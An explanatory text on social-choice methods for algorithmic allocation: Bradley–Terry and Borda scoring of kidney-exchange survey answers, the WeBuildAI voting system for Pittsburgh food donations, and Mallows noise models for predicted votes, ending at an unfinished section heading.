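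Respondents mentioned age most often as a relevant fact (80 times), followed by health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use (53), and general health unrelated to the kidneys (44). Freedman and colleagues kept only these three. Whether the patient had dependents came fourth, with 18 mentions. The researchers had some influence on the list because they dropped anything the exchange already considered, such as medical compatibility, and gave age as an example in their question, which they acknowledge probably made age more popular.

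The second survey reduced each feature to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, choosing which patient should receive the only available kidney.

Every participant in the kidney exchange survey answered every question that the eight profiles allow, so the model only had to combine the answers. The Moral Machine models, by contrast, had to predict judgments about dilemmas that nobody had seen.

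### One model for 289 people

Freedman and colleagues pooled all 8,092 answers and fitted one Bradley–Terry model to them. The model gives each profile i a score p_i, which stands for e^u in the earlier formula. The probability that a participant chooses profile i over profile j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Multiplying every score by the same number leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

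| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Average wins per participant, out of 7 | Score | Score computed from three feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94.0% | 6.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 76.8% | 5.4 | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63.2% | 4.4 | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56.1% | 3.9 | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 43.5% | 3.0 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
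| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36.3% | 2.5 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 1.7 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6.4% | 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column comes from a second version of the model, which has one weight for each feature instead of a free score for each profile. The published table appears to print these scores beside the wrong profiles. Feature effects multiply in this version, so the score of the 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has cancer must be the product of the scores of the two 30-year-olds with only one of these problems. Those two scores are published as 0.132 and 0.291, which multiply to 0.038, but the published table lists 0.038 for the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. All eight scores fit if the researchers' software listed them by profile ID, while the table's rows are ordered by popularity. The table above corrects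 for this, and both versions of the model then rank the profiles in the same order.

The top score is more than four times the next one. This means only that the model predicts about 81 percent of participants would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues, like Noothigattu and colleagues, warn against reading such a ratio as a ratio of values.

The system does not model individual participants or hold a vote. It also ignores who gave which answer, so its data are much the same whether 100 people would each choose X over Z 60 percent of the time, or 60 people would always choose X and 40 would always choose Z.

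Pooling does solve one problem of the Moral Machine models, many of which had no finite best-fitting weights. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows that Bradley–Terry scores have this problem when the alternatives split into two groups and one group wins every comparison with the other. Here, the 289 people disagreed on every pair, with 280 to 9 the most lopsided result, so all the scores are finite.

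### Transplants first, scores second

The system runs the integer program twice. In the first run every transplant has a weight of 1, and the computer records the largest possible number of transplants, Q. In the second run, the weight of a transplant is the score of the patient who receives the kidney, and the program has an additional constraint:

Σ |c| x_c ≥ Q,

where |c| is the number of pairs in c. The second run can only choose among plans that reach the maximum, and it picks the one with the highest total score.

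If a pair could join either a two-way or a three-way trade and nothing else differs, the system chooses the three-way trade, even if the two-way trade would save the most popular type of patient and the three-way trade the least popular. Freedman and colleagues had good reason for this restriction. Their survey never asked whether two patients with one profile should come before three with another, so the answers could not justify such a choice. The restriction also does what Greene and colleagues asked for in 2016, because public preferences cannot override it, however strong they are. But the researchers chose this principle without input from the survey participants.

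### What the scores changed

Freedman and colleagues tested the system on a simulated exchange designed to resemble the US one. Patient-donor pairs arrived and left each day, and the simulation made half of the planned transplants fall through because many real matches fail at the last minute. The researchers ran 20 five-year simulations with the scores and 20 without.

The algorithms with and without the scores both matched about 61.7 percent of pairs. Without them, patients of every profile had roughly a 62 percent chance of being matched, but the algorithm that used the scores matched the most popular profile nearly twice as often as the least popular.

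Almost all of this effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types. A patient with type O can only receive a kidney from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can only give to a type AB patient. Economists call a pair with either of these disadvantages "underdemanded." The scores substantially raised or lowered these pairs' chances of a match but made little difference to other pairs, most of which find a match however ties are broken. Using public opinion to break ties has little effect on the total number of transplants, but a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood could lose much of their chance of a kidney because of it.

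Freedman and colleagues did not say whether this counts for or against using such scores. They did not recommend using their own scores, because Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public and knew little about, for example, the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. They wrote that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

### Why the pooled scores amount to a Borda count

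Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with an example in which 100 people compare three patients. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict counts of 64, 71 and 59. Each prediction is off by one, but each patient's total number of wins is correct. Patient a won 63 + 72 = 135 comparisons, and the model predicts 64 + 71 = 135. The totals for b and c also match, at 95 and 70.

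Butler and Whelan note that maximum-likelihood scores always make each alternative's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

If everyone judges every pair, the scores rank the profiles by total wins. Suppose profile i has a higher score than profile j. Against any third profile k, i has the higher predicted win rate, because p_i / (p_i + p_k) is greater than p_j / (p_j + p_k). Against j, i's predicted win rate is more than half. Profile i therefore has more predicted wins than j, and since predicted wins equal actual wins, it also has more actual wins.

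Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, since a profile's Borda points from a participant equal the number of profiles ranked below it, and so the number of comparisons it wins in that participant's answers. In the table, the average number of wins per participant is also the average number of Borda points. (A participant whose answers form a cycle has no ranking, but it is still possible to count the wins.)

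*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and lists several later rediscoveries. The equation has become important again because AI companies fit Bradley–Terry models to people's ratings of chatbot answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters disagree, a model fitted to their pooled answers ranks the alternatives by Borda count, whether or not the developers intended a vote. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that each alternative can have any score. The kidney survey meets the first condition by design and the second in the version with free scores.

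The scores also give more information than a ranking, because the gaps between them vary a great deal. Freedman and colleagues tested whether the gaps matter by replacing the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order: 1 for the most popular profile, 0.999 for the next, and so on down to 0.993. Every plan in the second run includes the same number of patients, so subtracting 0.993 from each weight and multiplying the results by 1,000 does not change how the plans rank. The weights are therefore equivalent to 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the Borda points for a single ranking.

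The two sets of weights can rank plans differently. If one plan saves the most and least popular profiles and another saves the second and third most popular, the first plan wins under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second wins under the evenly spaced points, 11 to 7. In the simulations, however, the evenly spaced weights produced nearly the same matches, as did other weights with the same order. Many ties are probably like the one between patients 1 and 3, where a single place is at stake and only the order of the weights matters. Using the average Borda points as weights would presumably have given much the same result, so the survey acted much like a Borda count among 289 people.

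This makes pooling different from the averaging in the Moral Machine system. Every answer counts the same, so one very consistent participant cannot outweigh nine others. In the earlier example of nine voters against one, the average favored Z, but a pooled model would favor X, which would win about 54 percent of the comparisons.

This method shares Borda's weaknesses. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that participants may gain by misreporting their views. Suppose one of the 289 participants wanted the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks to finish ahead of the 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has cancer. This participant could vote against the 30-year-old in all seven comparisons, even against patients they considered less deserving, and each false answer would take a win away from the 30-year-old.

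### A pair on which the majority disagreed

Those two patients are adjacent in the table, and Borda ranks the 70-year-old higher, by 3.9 points to 3.0. But when participants compared the two directly, 151 chose the 30-year-old and 138 chose the 70-year-old. The pooled model predicts that 66 percent would choose the 70-year-old, but 48 percent did.

The 70-year-old finishes ahead because that profile won more often than the 30-year-old did against each of the other six profiles. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of Borda to favor widely acceptable alternatives over ones that win particular direct contests. The pooled model assumes that everyone's choices follow one common scale, so it cannot represent, for example, a group that always chooses the younger patient alongside a group that cares mainly about patients' drinking.

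Copeland's rule would have put the 30-year-old fourth and the 70-year-old fifth, and otherwise matched Borda's order. Pooling can also produce Copeland's order. Halpern and colleagues report that many AI developers replace the raters' answers on each pair with the majority answer before fitting the model, and that the fitted scores then rank alternatives by how many majority contests they win. Doing this with the kidney survey would have swapped the two patients.

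With the participants, features and answers held fixed, the choice between Borda and Copeland thus affects the order of one pair of profiles out of 28. The margin of 13 people could be due to chance, so the survey is weak evidence for either order. There is still a case for following the direct result. If the exchange has one kidney and must choose between these two patients, 289 people have answered that question, and it is odd to overrule the majority because of how the two compare with patients who are not under consideration.

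### Sampling a view instead of pooling

About 14 percent of the answers in the survey went against the majority on that pair. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure, 17 percent, for people's answers to a later set of 14 kidney dilemmas. The eight language models in the same study went against the majority in at most about 6 percent of answers. When the order of profiles is fixed, dissenters have no influence unless there are enough of them to change it. Eleven of the 289 participants preferred the healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily to the one who rarely drinks, and the pooled system will never break a tie between the two in favor of the heavy drinker.

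Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to give such views some weight. The method uses the same survey answers but learns a distribution of preferences instead of one set of scores. Each person has a list β of three weights, for youth, light drinking and the absence of cancer, and these lists follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, much as in the hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues. The likelihood of one participant's answers is

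L(μ, Σ) = E[ Π e^(β · x) / (e^(β · x) + e^(β · z)) ],

where the product runs over the participant's 28 answers, x is the patient chosen, z is the other patient, and E is the average over all possible β. Every factor in the product uses the same β. This keeps each person's answers together, so the model can distinguish a population that disagrees from one that merely answers erratically.

When a new pair enters the exchange, the system draws a β at random from the fitted distribution. It uses this β, plus random noise, to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. The β represents the views of a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's own, and stays the same for as long as the pair waits. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, including the constraint on the number of transplants.

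Freedman ran 50 five-year simulations with each of three algorithms, which used equal weights, pooled scores and sampled preferences. All three matched about 62 percent of patients. With sampling, each profile's chance of being matched fell between its chances under the other two algorithms, so popular profiles kept an advantage, but a smaller one than with pooled scores. Freedman also looked up each recipient's place, from 1 to 8, in the ranking drawn for the donor. The median of the average rank (lower is better) was 4.06 with equal weights, 3.66 with pooled scores and 3.24 with sampling.

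Freedman concludes that sampling satisfies the participants' preferences better. But the measure favors sampling by construction, because the function that ranks the recipient is the same one that set the weights.

A simplified example shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose 80 percent of people would give a kidney to patient X and 20 percent to patient Z, and the system decides by sampling one person's view. Under Freedman's measure, sampling always satisfies the person drawn, while always choosing X satisfies that person 80 percent of the time. If another person picked at random from the population judges the decision instead, always choosing X still satisfies the judge 80 percent of the time. Sampling satisfies the judge only when the two people agree, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

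| How the system breaks the tie | Chance that Z gets the kidney | Average share of people who agree with the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores | 0% | 80% |
| One sampled view | 20% | 68% |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 50% |

So sampling lowers average agreement but lets the minority prevail in some cases. In the example, the minority's share of the decisions equals its share of the population, as under random dictatorship, where one randomly chosen voter decides. Sampling also gives patients with unpopular profiles some chance of winning ties they would otherwise always lose.

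In Freedman's system, the weight of a plan adds up scores from several random draws, so a minority's chance of prevailing need not match its size. Take the three pairs from the earlier tie, and suppose the view drawn for pair 2 favors patient 1, with a score of 1.0 against 0.8 for patient 3. Patient 2 also receives a kidney in either plan, from donor 1 or donor 3, and the system has drawn separate views for those donors. If the view drawn for pair 1 gives patient 2 a score of 0.3, and the view drawn for pair 3 gives patient 2 a score of 0.6, the plan with patient 1 totals 1.3 and the plan with patient 3 totals 1.4. Patient 3 then gets the kidney because two draws differ about patient 2. With pooled scores, patient 2 would count the same in both plans and could not affect the choice. The assumption of a normal distribution may also blur the views of a small group whose priorities differ sharply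 from everyone else's.

### A lottery without a survey

Chang and colleagues also settle ties by chance, but without using opinions about who deserves a kidney. They choose among the best plans by a lottery, set up to make patients' chances of getting a kidney as equal as possible. One version maximizes the smallest chance any patient has, then the next smallest, and so on. In the tie among three pairs, patients 1 and 3 would each have a 50 percent chance.

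If the exchange allows only two-way trades, such a lottery does not reduce the number of transplants, because every pair that can trade belongs to some plan of maximum size. With longer cycles, fairness can conflict with maximizing the number of transplants. Suppose pair 2 can trade either with pair 1 or in a three-way cycle with pairs 3 and 4. The maximum-transplants constraint always selects the three-way cycle and leaves patient 1 with no chance. A lottery that picks each plan with probability one half gives patients 1, 3 and 4 an equal chance, but it lowers the expected number of transplants from 3 to 2.5. Chang and colleagues proved that any patient who belongs to a two-way or three-way cycle can be included in a plan that covers at most three fewer pairs than the maximum.

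In their simulations of an exchange over time, optimizing for fairness could also shorten waiting times. Shuffling the list of pairs before each run of the program worked almost as well.

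## Food donations in Pittsburgh: stakeholder models that vote on each delivery

In Pittsburgh, each participant had their own model, and all the models voted on every delivery. The car system instead averaged its individual models before any emergency arose, and the first kidney system pooled everyone's answers into one model. The Pittsburgh participants also knew the problem first-hand, because they gave the food, drove it, received it or decided where it went.

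412 Food Rescue wanted help because its dispatchers had more donations than they could comfortably handle and had come to distribute them unevenly, with 20 percent of the recipient organizations getting 70 percent of the donations. Lee and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience and memory, since dispatchers in a hurry tended to think of organizations they had used recently.

Two years earlier, for *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had interviewed the manager who then matched the donations. The manager started with organizations within about 30 minutes' drive, then considered how many people each one served, what food it could use and when it had last received some. The manager had 238 organizations to keep in mind, and admitted losing track of some and perhaps favoring others because they answered the phone or because a child there had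 smiled on the last visit.

Better records would help with forgetting, but the dispatchers also faced a trade-off between short drives and meeting the greatest need. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organization keeps drives short but favors those areas. Sending it where the need is greatest means longer drives, which makes it harder for 412 Food Rescue to find volunteers.

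People disagreed about this trade-off. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo showed interviewees three principles: give to the nearest organization, give every organization an equal chance, or give needier organizations a better chance. Three of the five volunteers thought equal chances were fairest, but none of the donors did. Three people from recipient organizations declined to rank the factors that might make one organization needier than another, and one of them could not say whose hunger was more important.

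That last view is hard to express in a pairwise comparison, because participants have to choose one pantry even if they think both have an equal claim. They could approximate it by always choosing the pantry that has waited longer, which amounts to taking turns.

### Two models for each participant

412 Food Rescue emailed its contacts, and Lee and colleagues accepted people roughly in the order they replied, while trying to keep the group diverse. They recruited eight people from recipient organizations, six donors and six volunteer drivers (a couple who answered together counted as one driver). All three employees who oversaw the matching also joined, bringing the total to 23. The study involved four or five sessions over a year and paid participants $10 an hour. Fifteen participants finished. The other eight, including four of the six donors, dropped out early because their jobs or schedules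 changed.

In the first session, participants answered the 40 to 50 comparisons described earlier, and the computer fitted a linear model to each person's answers. In the second, they each wrote a model by hand, giving points to different levels of the eight features, including travel time and type of food. The organization with the most points would get the donation. Participants then tested their rules on three to five comparisons and adjusted them. Unlike a linear model, a handwritten rule can favor medium-sized organizations.

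Writing rules also made people reconsider their answers. One volunteer had favored small organizations in some comparisons and large ones in others, and decided while writing a rule that size should not count. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, and the researchers used those answers to retrain the participants' learned models.

Before the third session, participants answered the same set of 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed each participant graphs of their two models, labeled only X and Y, and went through every comparison where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Each participant chose the model that better represented their thinking before learning which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

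Lee and colleagues report how often each model matched the 50 answers for 14 of the 15 participants:

| | Learned model | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 56% | 68% |
| Highest accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| Average | 83% | 78% |
| Participants for whom it was the more accurate | 10 | 3 |

The two models tied for one person. The lowest score was 28 correct answers out of 50, from one volunteer's learned model. Random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The same volunteer's handwritten rules got 40 right, so the volunteer had a fairly consistent view that the learned model failed to capture.

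The eight people who left early did not get this choice. Their learned models correctly predicted about 82 percent of the answers held back from the fitting, close to the average for the other participants. But these models cast more than a third of the final votes, and the eight people had left before the session for checking them.

### The director who rejected the more accurate model

For one participant, who directed a shelter and food pantry, the learned model matched 45 of the 50 answers and the handwritten rules matched 38. The director chose the rules. Matching more answers did not matter to the director, who distrusted the answers themselves and thought a policy should follow from principles instead of a series of reactions to cases.

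If the director was right, a model that reproduces the answers more faithfully also reproduces more of the mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues had asked whether a model should copy people's inconsistencies or correct them. A test on new comparisons can't answer that question, because it treats a person's answers as the standard. People can still use the test to see how far their principles differ from their choices in specific cases, and the director knew this before choosing.

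One of the three employees had the opposite reaction. The comparisons made the employee think of daily operations, and the learned model gave a lot of weight to travel time, while the handwritten rules gave more weight to income and poverty. The employee liked the rules as an ideal but chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people may express their ideals when writing rules, but think of real organizations and practical limits when making comparisons. This explanation is tentative because the study had so few participants. Many of them had also built their learned model last, so it may simply have been closer to their current opinion. For this employee, the two methods produced different priorities, and the choice between them determined how the employee's model would vote on every donation.

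### What one employee's vote was worth

The system combines the 23 models' rankings with a Borda count, so if 380 organizations are eligible, first place in a ranking is worth 379 points. The calculation took about five seconds per donation.

Lee and colleagues chose Borda because it is fairly simple and because some of them had proved that it tolerates errors in the predicted rankings. When they explained it to the participants, they avoided calling it "democratic" or "equal." Five people liked that every organization gets a score, and four described it as democratic or compared it to elections they knew. But three had trouble thinking of any alternative, so their acceptance is weak evidence for Borda over another rule.

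The votes do not count equally. Each group has a *group weight*, its share of the total vote, and the members of the group divide it evenly:

| Group | Group weight | Models | Weight of one model | Group's share if all models counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3% | 13% |
| Recipient organizations | 24% | 8 | 3.0% | 35% |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2% | 26% |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8% | 26% |

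An organization's score is then

S(x) = Σ w_i (m − r_i(x)),

where w_i is the weight of participant i's model, m is the number of organizations and r_i(x) is the place of organization x in that model's ranking.

Each employee's model has about 15 percent of the vote (46/3), so the employee who hesitated between two models was deciding how that share would be cast. Each donor's model has about 1.8 percent (11/6). One employee's vote therefore counts as much as about 8.4 donors' votes, which is more than all six donors have together. If a donor's model moved a pantry from last place to first among 380, an employee's model could cancel the effect by moving the same pantry down about 45 places.

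If only two organizations were available and the three staff models agreed, any two other models would be enough to give them a majority, unless both belonged to donors. If all votes counted equally, the staff models would need nine other models.

### Who chose the weights

The four group weights are averages of the shares that participants proposed. At an early workshop and in the final session, Lee and colleagues asked whether the groups should have equal influence, and all but one person thought that influence should depend on a group's role. Of the 15 people whose answers the researchers counted, 13 gave the most weight to the staff, who run the operation and know all of it. Fourteen put donors last or tied for last, and the donors agreed, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

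This is unusually open for an automated system. But combining people's proposals for the voting weights also required weights, and the researchers had to choose those. They counted each person's proposal equally and took the mean. They also chose the groups and decided that each group would divide its weight evenly. All three employees gave an opinion, but at most three of the six donors did, because the others had left and had not attended the workshop.

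Each employee had 8.4 times as much influence as each donor, in large part because each group's weight was divided among its members. The participants gave the staff 4.2 times as much weight as the donors, and the division doubled that ratio because there were twice as many donors as employees. Nobody voted on how many people each group would have, yet each donor would have had twice the influence if the researchers had recruited only three.

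The participants gave the staff more say because the staff understand the work, although a pantry or its clients may have more to lose from a bad decision. Other participants might have started from how much each group could lose and chosen very different weights.

Lee and colleagues thought it virtually impossible for a participant to gain by giving false answers, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. That seems right for a donor or a driver, but an organization that receives food has features that change little from one donation to the next. One participant worked at a pantry with 500 clients in a neighborhood with 5 percent poverty, and another at a pantry with 200 clients in a neighborhood with 53 percent poverty. The first pantry would usually gain from a higher weight on size, and the second from a higher weight on poverty. Each of these participants has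 only 3 percent of the total vote, and there is no evidence that anyone gave false answers to gain an advantage. All the participants favored neighborhoods with higher poverty over those with lower poverty.

### From hundreds of organizations to a list of twelve

In the kidney survey, Borda and Copeland disagreed on one of 28 pairs of profiles. The choice of rule probably matters more with hundreds of organizations. The top twelve often did not include any group's first choice, not even that of the staff, who had 46 percent of the vote. Seven participants asked to see those first choices too.

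Borda can easily produce such a list. Suppose the staff models all rank a pantry first and all the other models rank it 100th. The pantry's weighted average rank is about 54, so it loses to a pantry that every model ranks 15th. Plurality, which counts only first places, would favor the staff's choice unless the other groups agreed on a favorite. Borda's winner is easier for everyone to accept, but a group with a strong reason for its first choice may never see that choice on the screen.

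For each organization on the list, the screen showed its Borda score as a share of the maximum, its average place in each group's rankings, and any features on which it was among the top 10 percent of recipients. The dispatcher then chose one. Almost all participants wanted a person to make the final decision, because a dispatcher might know things that the eight features leave out. One employee's example was knowing that people at a certain place love peaches and bake peach pies.

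The staff hold nearly half of the vote that produces the list, and they also choose from it. One employee said that the other groups' rankings might serve as a tiebreaker between two similar organizations, which would give those groups a much smaller role than their voting weights imply.

### Replaying five months of donations

To test the system, Lee and colleagues compared the dispatchers' choices for 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 with those the system would have made. They excluded organizations that did not accept the type of food donated or would not be open long enough that day.

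| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is perfect equality, 100 is everything to one organization) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's neighborhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
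| Median household income in the recipient's neighborhood | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more of it to poor neighborhoods, and the typical drive was slightly shorter. These improvements were possible probably because the dispatchers had not been making the best possible trade-off between need and distance. They chose from the organizations they remembered, whereas the system considered every eligible one and could find a needy pantry nearby that they had overlooked.

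The comparison probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. Dispatchers had to find an organization that answered the phone and accepted the donation, while the replay counted every open organization that handled the food as available. Dispatchers may have assigned some of the long drives only after one or two other organizations didn't answer or said no.

The results also can't show what the vote contributed, because Lee and colleagues did not report testing another way of combining the same models. Two of the eight features record past donations, and a model with a sensible weight on either one will spread the food around, whether it is used alone or with 22 others. The researchers also compared the system with a lottery among the eligible organizations. The lottery distributed food even more equally, with a Gini index of 32, but it did not favor poorer neighborhoods.

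The participants' priorities were also fairly similar. Distance was among the top three features in every group's average profile, and every group favored organizations in greater need. The main difference was that the staff put much more weight on travel time and the last donation than on anything else, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly over all the features except size. With that much agreement, many ways of combining the models might have produced similar totals, even if they sent particular donations to different places.

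### What the participants thought was fair

All the participants interviewed at the end said the effort to include different groups made the system seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in 412 Food Rescue. One volunteer called the method "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" trying to work it out alone. Eight participants also became more sympathetic to the organization, some because they had found the choices hard to make.

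Another volunteer had given high weights to food access, income and poverty. After the group profiles showed that the staff had not, she trusted the organization less, though she still considered the system fair because everyone had helped build it. She also wondered whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had, which a vote cannot measure.

These interviews support asking people for their views and showing them the results. They provide little evidence about the voting rule, because nobody saw an alternative in operation. The participants had volunteered, stayed for up to a year and come to know the researchers, and one donor considered the system fair partly because they trusted the researchers. People who had no part in building the system might judge it differently.

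The models were useful even before they were used for voting. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One employee concluded that the organization had probably been hearing mostly from people who complained. The employees also discovered that they disagreed, with some favoring medium-sized organizations and others large ones.

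### The people who eat the food

The people who depend on the donations had neither models nor votes. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of contact details and to clients' inexperience. Clients usually don't know where a pantry's food comes from, so they lack the experience to judge how a decision affects drivers or donors. Only the eight people from recipient organizations stood in for them. Each had 3 percent of the vote, and one worked at an animal shelter.

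Clients' limited experience could have justified giving them a small weight, but it seems too weak a reason to give them none. Donors, too, see only part of the process, and the participants gave them a small weight instead of leaving them out. Clients also know things that others do not, such as which food runs out and how hard it is to reach another pantry.

Researchers could find clients without a mailing list. For the earlier study, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo interviewed five clients at a food pantry, with its director's permission, while they waited their turn. The interviews took about 15 minutes each, far less time than a model would require. All five clients thought that organizations in greater need should have a better chance of receiving donations, and one suggested that people should vote on which factors determine need. Lee and colleagues later built something close to that, but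 they did not include clients.

Four of those five clients were African American. Everyone who built a voting model was white except one person, who was Asian. Lee and colleagues say this reflects the racial makeup of volunteers and nonprofit staff in Pittsburgh, and they planned to recruit members of minorities for the next version. Of the 16 participants who answered a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree.

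The absence could affect the results. In the earlier interviews, a Black volunteer in her sixties objected to sending food to the nearest organization, because Black neighborhoods were far from the donors and would miss out again. Travel time later became one of the two features that mattered most to the staff, who held 46 percent of the vote. The comparisons also left out addresses, so participants could correct for past neglect of particular neighborhoods only indirectly, through features such as poverty and past donations.

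In the replay, the system sent more food to poor areas than the dispatchers had, so the participants had some concern for people unlike themselves. But a voting rule can only count rankings that someone provided, and changing the group weights would only have shifted influence among the people already included.

### What the dispatchers use now

The voting system seems never to have gone into service. Noothigattu and colleagues mentioned it in 2017 as an application in progress, and by 2019 Lee and colleagues had connected it to the organization's database. Participants tried it on a researcher's laptop in the final session, and the next step was to use it in the field. Kahng reprinted the study in a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, where field use was still the next step, although the chapter largely repeats the 2019 text. Procaccia, who worked on the project,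 still presented only the results on historical data in the 2026 lecture.

412 Food Rescue's dispatchers now use a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero, a nonprofit that makes software for food rescue organizations, introduced it in 2024. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to research with Jonathan Lynn and Min Kyung Lee, the first author of *WeBuildAI*. The tool removes organizations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, favoring those that are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while. The description doesn't mention personal models or voting.

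Distance and time since the last donation are the two features the three employees had weighted most heavily. Poverty, income and food access, which the worried volunteer had put first, do not appear in the tool. The software had to serve many cities instead of one. Food Rescue Hero considered data on food insecurity, but such data are patchy across the regions where its partners work, and it did not want a tool that worked better in some places than in others.

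The simpler tool appears to help with the original problem. A few months after the tool's release, Food Rescue Hero (2024) reported that organizations which had received few donations were getting more. Ridge later wrote in *People Over Algorithms* that deliveries to sites in the lowest quarter had doubled since the launch. Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, gives no comparison group, and sites with unusually few deliveries in one period would tend to get more in the next even without the tool. The lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue also says the tool has made it easier to spread donations to newer and underserved organizations.

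Alexandros Psomas, another of the *WeBuildAI* researchers, later helped build a system for Indiana that does not use voters. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the system, which has been in use since April 2024 and finds food banks for truck drivers whose loads a store or warehouse has rejected. For each driver, it identifies the food bank nearest the start of the trip and the one nearest the end, then offers the load to whichever has so far received less food per person served. If that food bank declines, the system looks for another.

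Drivers are guaranteed a trip at most three times as long as the shortest route that passes through any food bank. If the program picks the food bank nearest the start, the driver could go there, come back and then take the shortest route. This detour adds twice the distance to that food bank, which is at most twice the length of the shortest route because no food bank is closer to the start. The same reasoning applies if the program picks the food bank nearest the destination. Mertzanidis and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee drivers a factor below three and still guarantee food banks a meaningful degree of equality in every case.

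The designers' own rule gives people nearly equal amounts of food in the long run, provided that the number of trips starting and ending in each place is roughly proportional to the number of people there who lack food. In simulations for Indiana, drivers traveled on average 12 percent farther than they would have on their best route. The designers chose this balance between drivers and food banks when they decided what to guarantee, whereas the Pittsburgh participants had spent a year expressing their preferred balance through comparisons, rules and weights.

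## Which voting rule withstands wrongly predicted votes

The Pittsburgh system applied the Borda count to votes predicted by its learned models. On average, these models got about one comparison in six wrong, so the predicted rankings must have differed from the ones the participants would have given. Kahng and colleagues, who were building the system at the time, asked which voting rules are likely to return the same result on predicted votes as on the true ones, and their answer favored Borda.

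### How predictions go wrong

Kahng and colleagues described the errors with the *Mallows model*, which dates from 1957. It starts from one ranking and makes every other ranking less probable the more pairs of alternatives it puts in a different order. If a predicted ranking differs from the voter's true ranking on d pairs, its probability is

φ^d / Z,

where the noise parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When φ is close to 0, the prediction is almost always right. When φ is 1, every ranking is equally probable.

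Suppose a voter's true ranking is x, y, z and φ is 0.15. The model predicts this ranking with probability 74 percent. The two rankings that swap one pair of neighbors each have probability 11 percent, the two that get two pairs wrong each have 1.7 percent, and the complete reversal has 0.25 percent.

Researchers have usually applied such models to a single correct ranking that all the voters perceive imperfectly. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, for example, Conitzer (2012) asked which voting rules best estimate the correct outcome under some model of the voters' errors. Kahng and colleagues instead gave each voter their own true ranking, so voters can disagree without anyone being mistaken, and the only errors are in the machine's predictions.

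### What 90 percent accuracy means

Nobody can observe φ directly, but researchers can measure how often a model predicts a comparison correctly. Kahng and colleagues put this figure at about 90 percent for the food donation models. Under the Mallows model, the probability of putting a voter's first and κ-th alternatives in the right order is

κ / (1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1) / (1 − φ^(κ−1)).

For neighbors, κ is 2 and the formula reduces to 1/(1 + φ), which equals 0.9 when φ is about 0.11. With so little noise, a model would almost never confuse two alternatives 30 places apart, which Kahng and colleagues thought too optimistic. They instead assumed that the 90 percent applies to alternatives an unknown distance apart, and proved their result for Borda for any κ. The same measured accuracy can therefore result from very different amounts of noise. If it applies to the first and tenth alternatives,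 φ is about 0.71, and the model orders neighbors correctly only 58 percent of the time.

A model's accuracy can also be a poor guide to its effect on the group's result. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) tested methods for filling in missing votes on online deliberation platforms, using a million votes from more than 90,000 people. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion.

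### Two theorems

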